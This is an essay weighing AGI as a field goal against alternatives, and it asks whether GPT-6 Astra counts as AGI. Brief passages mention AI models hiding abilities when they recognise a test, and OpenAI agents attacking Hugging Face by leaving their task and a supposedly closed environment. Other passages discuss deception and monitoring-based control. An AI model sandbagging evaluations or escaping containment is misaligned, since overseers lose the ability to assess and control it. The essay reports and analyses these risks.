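Builders of general systems can reply that they don't need to list every use, because they can test for dangerous abilities, as Shah and colleagues plan to. A model without such an ability cannot misuse it, whatever anyone asks it to do. This answer works well for a short list of catastrophes, but less well for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, which can arise in countless uses and require no unusual ability. Testing also fails if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

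A safety case can cover more, because the developer can limit it to one setting with specified tools, permissions and monitoring. Those limits define the operating conditions, which the model lacks on its own. A hospital could test a general model on summarising its own patients' notes, approve it for that job and block it from doing anything else. Employers already take this approach with people, and don't test a nurse for every job a person could do.

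But an AI system given a narrow task can still act outside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a defined task and an environment that OpenAI believed was closed, and they went outside both. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, who worry about much more capable AI, share part of Gebru and Torres's concern. They want governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

Gebru and Torres are right that no set of tests could show a general system to be safe for every use. Their argument does not rule out a sound safety case for one use of a system, as long as the restrictions on its use hold. It is strongest against companies that sell a model as an assistant for everything, because they have given up the restrictions that would make a safety case possible.

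### The Fields medallists' declaration

A system can be safe and capable and still serve the wrong goal. Mathematicians had to confront this possibility after OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against the race to solve such problems. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

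The medallists concede that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they dispute the goal. Solving problems, they write, is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce the solution without any of this. OpenAI's paper on Navier-Stokes ran to 166 pages with little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the medallists, compared the difference to that between landing on the summit of Everest by air and climbing it.

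*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that understanding matters to everyone who uses mathematics, not only to mathematicians who enjoy working towards it, because understanding and usefulness cannot be separated. People who lack the understanding do not know which questions to ask, so they cannot simply request the answers they need.

The declaration fits the goal lottery well. AI companies took up famous problems because they make impressive tests, and the tests became targets. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao fears companies are using AI in mathematics mainly to test their models and not to help science. By then OpenAI had released more than 350 further results. But the medallists object to a particular way of using AI, and they think it could speed up genuine mathematical study. Their declaration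 does not mention AGI, let alone reject it.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but the declaration drew criticism. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians build on it anyway, and he expects them to treat AI's proofs the same way. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the point. But he finds it odd to blame machines for producing what the profession rewards, since universities have long judged mathematicians by counting papers and citations.

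In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, raises the deeper objection that some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. This is the case for pluralism applied to the medallists' letter, which also named one primary goal for a whole field. It does not answer their other complaints, including that companies rush to announce results and fail to credit earlier work. OpenAI has given Gowers free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

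### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some critics would replace AGI with another single goal. Judah Goldfeder, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and two colleagues propose one in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. They expect a collection of specialized systems to work best, and argue that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also do laundry.

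Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal must be feasible, must not contradict itself, and must let people measure progress towards it. They think each existing definition of AGI fails at least one of these conditions. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. If a system divides a fixed budget *E* evenly among *N* tasks, each task gets *E*/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

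This does rule out a machine that excels at everything imaginable. But Goldfeder and colleagues use similar reasoning against Morris and colleagues, who require AGI to do only most of the cognitive tasks that people do. Dividing the budget also assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who has learned algebra needs less time to learn physics, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a model can benefit from training on several tasks that share a structure.

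It is hard to find a version of the feasibility condition that AGI fails but Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, passes. If a goal is feasible whenever no known theorem rules it out, human-level AGI passes too. If somebody must know how to reach the goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence fails, since they call it only "potentially realizable" through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would also meet most definitions of AGI once it had learned those tasks. Anyone persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible should therefore doubt this goal too. The goal also can't be fully measured yet, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task "useful".

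The condition itself is also too strict. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He had no realistic chance, but he discovered for himself how the differences between successive powers behave, and he later understood that subject much better as a result. A city can likewise aim for no road deaths without believing it will get there, because each step saves lives. An unreachable goal is a bad one when only full success is useful, or when nobody can tell whether they are getting closer. Feasibility therefore matters much less to a researcher whose partial results are useful than to an investor who will profit only if AGI arrives.

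Part of the case for the new goal is that language models have a basic flaw. They produce text one piece at a time, and LeCun argues that their errors accumulate. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces in a row are all correct is

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each piece of an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and errors are independent and never corrected, an answer of 1,000 pieces is entirely correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces about once in 22,000 tries. But a system that checks its work can find and correct mistakes. AI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem after 88 hours of work, which suggests that accumulating errors are not the barrier that this calculation implies.

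Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes a goal that is easier to measure than AGI: a system that does well on many kinds of task without any settings for a person to tune. Developers now choose dozens of these settings, such as how fast a network learns and how many layers it has. They could measure progress by counting how many remain, though they would have to agree on which ones to count. Kriuk presents this goal as a stage on the way to AGI, so a specific goal need not compete with AGI.

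### The defence of AGI as a goal

Supporters of AGI can point to what people have achieved by pursuing it. The founders of DeepMind wanted to build general intelligence, and their company produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even Gebru said on the podcast that without the goal of AGI, companies would probably not have built ever larger language models. She regrets this, but her account supports the claim that a shared goal can organise a field. Researchers with the same aim can also share software and compare results, and one ambitious goal attracts people and money that many modest ones might not.

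A second argument comes from experience with general methods. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described what he called "the bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. For example, Gowers's group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the work. If general systems keep overtaking the tools that specialists design, a field that funds only specific goals may spend its money on work that will soon be obsolete.

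This is strong evidence for general methods, but a general method can serve a specific goal. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and point out that, as computing power grows, developers need to know less about proteins to predict their shapes. Developers still do better if they concentrate on proteins. AlphaFold is an example, even though it came from a company whose goal was AGI.

Sharing a goal also did not help AI researchers choose the right method in the past. They hoped to match human intelligence in 1955, but for decades most of them neglected the neural networks that now lead the field. Companies meanwhile put their money into expert systems, which followed rules that human specialists supplied. Neural networks survived because a minority of researchers kept working on them. This history supports letting some researchers pursue AGI, which pluralism allows, much more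 than it supports making AGI the goal of the whole field.

### Which traps depend on AGI being distant

If AGI is close, some of the six traps become less serious, bad science most of all. Researchers are most tempted to make loose claims about "imagination" when their systems can do little that is impressive in itself. Solving a famous open problem is evidence of ability whatever anyone calls it, and it can't be explained by test answers in the training data, which is Gebru's concern. Researchers could still be wrong about how the system did it, or about what else it can do.

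The illusion of consensus would fade once a system passed every proposed threshold for AGI. Until then, progress makes it worse, because a system may meet one definition and fail another, and the choice of definition matters more when contracts and laws depend on it.

Only half of the goal lottery argument depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is far away, companies may be spending fortunes on something that will not arrive in time to repay them, an objection that weakens as AGI gets closer. The medallists object that companies can reach the goal they measure and still miss the purpose behind it. They raised this objection after the machines had succeeded, so it does not weaken as AGI gets closer.

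The objections about value-neutrality, generality debt and exclusion do not depend on AGI being distant. Someone has to choose which abilities count as intelligence whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Generality debt causes problems when people start to rely on a system whose developers never decided what it was for, and those problems get worse as systems become more capable. Exclusion also becomes more serious as AGI approaches. If nobody can build AGI, a private agreement about what counts as AGI affects little beyond the two companies' contract, but if somebody can, the agreement could help decide who controls it.

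## The case for preparing institutions without settling the question

Governments, hospitals and employers have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone can tell them how close AGI is. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think these institutions can decide well without knowing. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. It describes today's AI, predicts its most likely future and advises how to treat it.

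The word "normal" is contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it even to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, rejected the label in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

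### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn these methods into products that do particular jobs. People and organisations then adopt the products, which often means changing how they work. AI affects the economy only at this last stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

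Applications take longer to develop than methods when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took over two decades because a car practising on real roads can kill someone. Many organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, which a model cannot learn from documents.

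Adoption can take longer still. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

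That survey is now old, but Narayanan has not changed his forecast. In 2026 he told Yascha Mounk that he expects the large effects "over a period of decades, not months or years" (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). In November of that year, Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

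### The sepsis tool

One of their examples is a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, put the program's accuracy at between 76% and 83%, on a scale where guessing would score 50%. The first full independent study found 63%, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency*. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers applied the program to the records of about 30,000 patients and estimated that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

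The sepsis-warning program had learned from past records, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so in old records a prescription is a strong sign of it. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no such prescription yet. When researchers restricted the program to data from before any treatment or test for sepsis, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

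Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow to use complex models for important decisions because the models' errors are hard to catch. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

The sepsis tool is a poor example of slow adoption, however. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that about 170 hospitals and other care providers had adopted it since 2017, and that US regulators did not have to review it first. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Epic paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim in their essay that a system will have to prove itself on less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, but these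 hospitals trusted a tool that had not proved itself. Although useful adoption may well take decades, institutions can adopt a tool quickly if they are careless.

### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

People who expect superintelligence often picture intelligence as a single scale, with animals near the bottom, humans higher up and AI eventually far above both. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure it on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, also argues that no single number can capture general intelligence without arbitrary choices. But a machine could exceed the best humans at nearly every kind of cognitive work even if nobody could combine those abilities into one score.

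In their better argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the planet's climate. People would lose control of AI only if it became very capable and then acquired a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they want to keep AI from gaining that power by limiting what systems can access, monitoring them and making their actions reversible. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control.

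The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also warns against equating intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he describes being asked whether defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals makes Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. The Substack writer oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that powerful people hire the physicists they need, and that an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems.

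Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. oliviahelens objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also improves the human team. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which matters in chess but in few real jobs. But speed does not explain why AlphaFold reached about 90% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins when human methods had stalled at about 40%.

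This objection defeats the definition but leaves two testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained people already do almost as well at both as chance allows.

### Resilience instead of drastic measures

If a superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in a few hands that governments can watch. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and think it would backfire if AI is normal technology. They worry most about what people will do with AI, from terrorism to ordinary exploitation, and concentrating control would give a few companies more power over everyone else. It would also make a single flaw more dangerous, as happened when worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s.

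They prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage when it does. Take phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to steal a password. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the customer is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack anyway, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor sort such policies into four groups:

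- protecting democratic institutions, a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- setting up early warnings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders use AI
- encouraging competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They describe all their recommendations except the competition measures as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but would still promote both cautiously and be ready to change course.

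They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, very little is known about how criminals use AI, and governments could fund research on this or require companies to report failures. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

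### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They founded it on four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
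- Institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Managing the risks requires many defences, of which alignment is one, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. People who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. People who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them are at the bottom right. STABL is at the top right, where people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

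For example, someone at the top left expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and someone at the bottom right answers that clinical trials of new medicines will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but want to ask whether they could be faster.

The chart is less neutral than it looks, because it makes a disagreement over a forecast look like a failure to take bottlenecks seriously. A person can study the bottlenecks carefully and still conclude that AI will soon remove most of them.

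The 2026 statement keeps the 2025 essay's central claim about bottlenecks but changes the emphasis. The essay said that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", while the statement calls for "dramatic institutional change". These positions are compatible, since reforming drug trials is very different from restricting who may build AI. Still, the 2026 statement gives a stronger impression that present institutions are not ready.

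The larger change concerns AI that automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave this possibility one short paragraph, expected automation to increase gradually, and wrote that the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". Now the first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that existing tests exaggerate this progress because they mostly use tasks with answers that are easy to check. In their own trial, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the August 2026 results as early evidence from two case studies, which is limited evidence about a technology that is changing quickly.

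Kapoor and colleagues want these measurements as an early warning of AI's potential impacts. That is sensible, but they thereby concede that faster progress in methods could bring those impacts sooner, since otherwise nobody would need the warning.

### Whether capable agents could remove the bottlenecks

Steam, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, but AI that improves itself could do so in years, according to AEI's *The Coming Acceleration*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two each leading laboratory will have an effective workforce of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

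A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, helps to locate the disagreement. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of trials. AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave seven years of trials, so the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that speeding up the same part of the work even more soon makes almost no difference. But their critics expect AI to speed up a larger share of the work as well. If AI also halved the time spent on trials, the total would fall to three and a half years.

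Narayanan and Kapoor gave social media feeds as an example of a product that still needed about a million lines of hand-written code around the AI model. oliviahelens replies that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of the programming tool Claude Code.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A more capable model, for example, does not change the law on who pays for its mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise found that organisations hesitate to build AI into their core work when nobody has clear responsibility for it. This is a good reply for hospitals and courts. It is weaker where new companies can compete with established ones, because a company that starts with AI agents has no existing operations to reorganise.

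### Whether resilience works against a fast or hostile system

Slow adoption is also a problem for resilience. If hospitals and power companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, they may be just as slow to adopt defences against it, while attackers can use it without waiting for institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. This works only if defenders act on what they find, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage this defensive work.

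An AI system that hid its aims would be harder to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. oliviahelens thinks AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future choices that nobody can measure in advance. Even if the asteroid comparison is right, the asteroid deserved attention until the better measurements came in.

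The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They had written that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so safeguards added only at deployment would have come too late. Yet OpenAI responded with better isolation and monitoring, which are the ordinary security measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

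### The forecast the position depends on

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the question of whether AGI is possible, but they still rely on a forecast. Their argument for early warnings and incident reports would hold equally well if Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody can build AGI. They describe their thesis as "a very weak claim", that a long chain of causes connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society. Almost anyone could accept this, but a government cannot infer from it whether the chain takes three years or thirty, and the case against drastic measures needs something closer to thirty.

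The forecast matters most for open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. A government can rewrite a reporting rule or merge two regulators, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

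## Whether today's systems already count as AGI

A government that plans to change course when AGI arrives has to be able to recognise it. In September 2026 two executives announced that AGI was already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

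### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman presented his claim as a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves, and OpenAI did not make the claim in its launch materials. He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

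Huang did not define AGI in his post. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had also declared AGI's arrival in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant being able to create a $1 billion company. According to R&D World, he was thinking of an app that becomes popular for a while and then "kind of dies away", and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen.

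Both men's companies benefit if people believe them. Nvidia sells the chips, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested it was "sort of" here. These financial interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they do not make the claim false.

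### How Astra compares with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, looked for that evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. The society therefore compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed since 1950.

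The oldest proposal is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The society had no result for Astra and relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It did the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Some other proposals require a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. The Employment Test, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, measures how many paid human jobs a machine could do.

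Astra's direct results on newer benchmarks are uneven. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a whole workflow, it scored 41.4%.

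The society also warns against crediting Astra with what other models have done. OpenAI's proposed Navier-Stokes proof that September came from a more capable internal model, and the company used Astra only to formalise and check it. This matters because generality has to be shown in a single system. A company with one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at office work does not yet have a model that excels at both.

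### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Much of the argument about Astra concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it on about 500 members of the public not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game.

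In the spring of 2026, models could solve almost none of the tasks in the ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

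Astra's score depends on the harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". In the standard harness, a model can carry only its written notes from one request to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

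Suppose that Astra pulls a lever, sees a distant door open and infers that the lever's colour may matter. In the standard harness, it will lose that inference unless it writes it down, and may have to work it out again a few moves later. ARC Prize's figures fit this explanation. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it produced and read about half as much text with the adapter. The amount of reasoning Astra did at each step also hardly affected its scores with the adapter, which stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already found in July that the same two changes tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

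Each score is useful for a different comparison. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so the fair measure of progress since the spring is the rise from 0.43% to 62.7%. The adapter is better for comparing Astra with people, who remembered their earlier moves when they took the test. With the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure for longer. People are still much cheaper, since that run cost $17,332 and ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game before bonuses. The same money would have bought roughly 1,350 human attempts.

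ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it warned that even a full score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

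### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus called the model very impressive, but argued that a model can excel at some problems and still be incompetent at those that are hard to state formally. He was pleased that Astra used a compact symbolic code to write down the rules it discovered in the ARC games, since he has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He considers the key question to be how reliably Astra can do this elsewhere.

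Marcus can also point to a standard that he set before anyone had heard of Astra. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that it would be strong evidence of generality if AI could do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
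2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement
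8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

A separate system for each task would not count, although developers may adapt a system somewhat, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide whether a system counts.

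When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The user gleem shared his post for discussion on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. After Huang's announcement, Marcus allowed that Astra met one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned Daily News summary that does not specify which. Both counts date from September and come from Marcus, who is a party to the bet. Astra's work on the Navier-Stokes proof is good evidence for the tenth task, though the judges are to require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October makes a strong case for the ninth, if the judges accept mathematics as science. No comparable evidence is known for the screenplays.

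Forrester, a research company, complains that several of these tasks demand superintelligence. The numbers support this complaint. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the ten tasks, and experts another two. To pass, a system that did all six would still need two of the remaining four, which Marcus and Brundage chose to test the limits of the most capable people. Hardly any human could pass, so a system might fail the bet and still match people across most cognitive tasks.

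But Forrester's own standard is too low. Forrester says AGI has arrived in a "competent" form that works within a specific domain and under close supervision. A spreadsheet assistant might fit that description, yet it hardly seems general.

### Four readings of the same kind of system

People who helped shape the field disagree as much as the executives and their critics do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", years before Astra. He considers predicting the next word a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Once a model has mastered it, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

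Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects to how much text such models need for training, and would also expect a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human being and to reason better. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026, before Astra's release, Yann LeCun suggested that current language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

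Astra's results are most awkward for LeCun. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar games and no instructions, which is close to what he asked for, and Astra usually learned them in fewer moves than people did. He could reply that Astra was prepared by training on a vast amount of other material. But people also bring years of experience to a new game, so he would have to explain how much preparation is too much.

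Goertzel reports that he could have done everything he has seen Astra do. This doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because the same is true of a pocket calculator. Astra would be AGI by most definitions if it could do *everything* he can do, and faster, but he doesn't report that.

### Three definitions, three verdicts

The definitions from the opening section give different answers when applied to Astra.

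| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Arguably | It handles a very wide range of tasks, but the definition has no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not on the evidence so far | It fails many office tasks, and much valuable work is physical |
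| Morris and colleagues, Emerging level | Yes | They already placed the language models of 2023 here |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Unknown | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, Exceptional level | Not on the evidence so far | It would have to reach the 99th percentile on most of those tasks |

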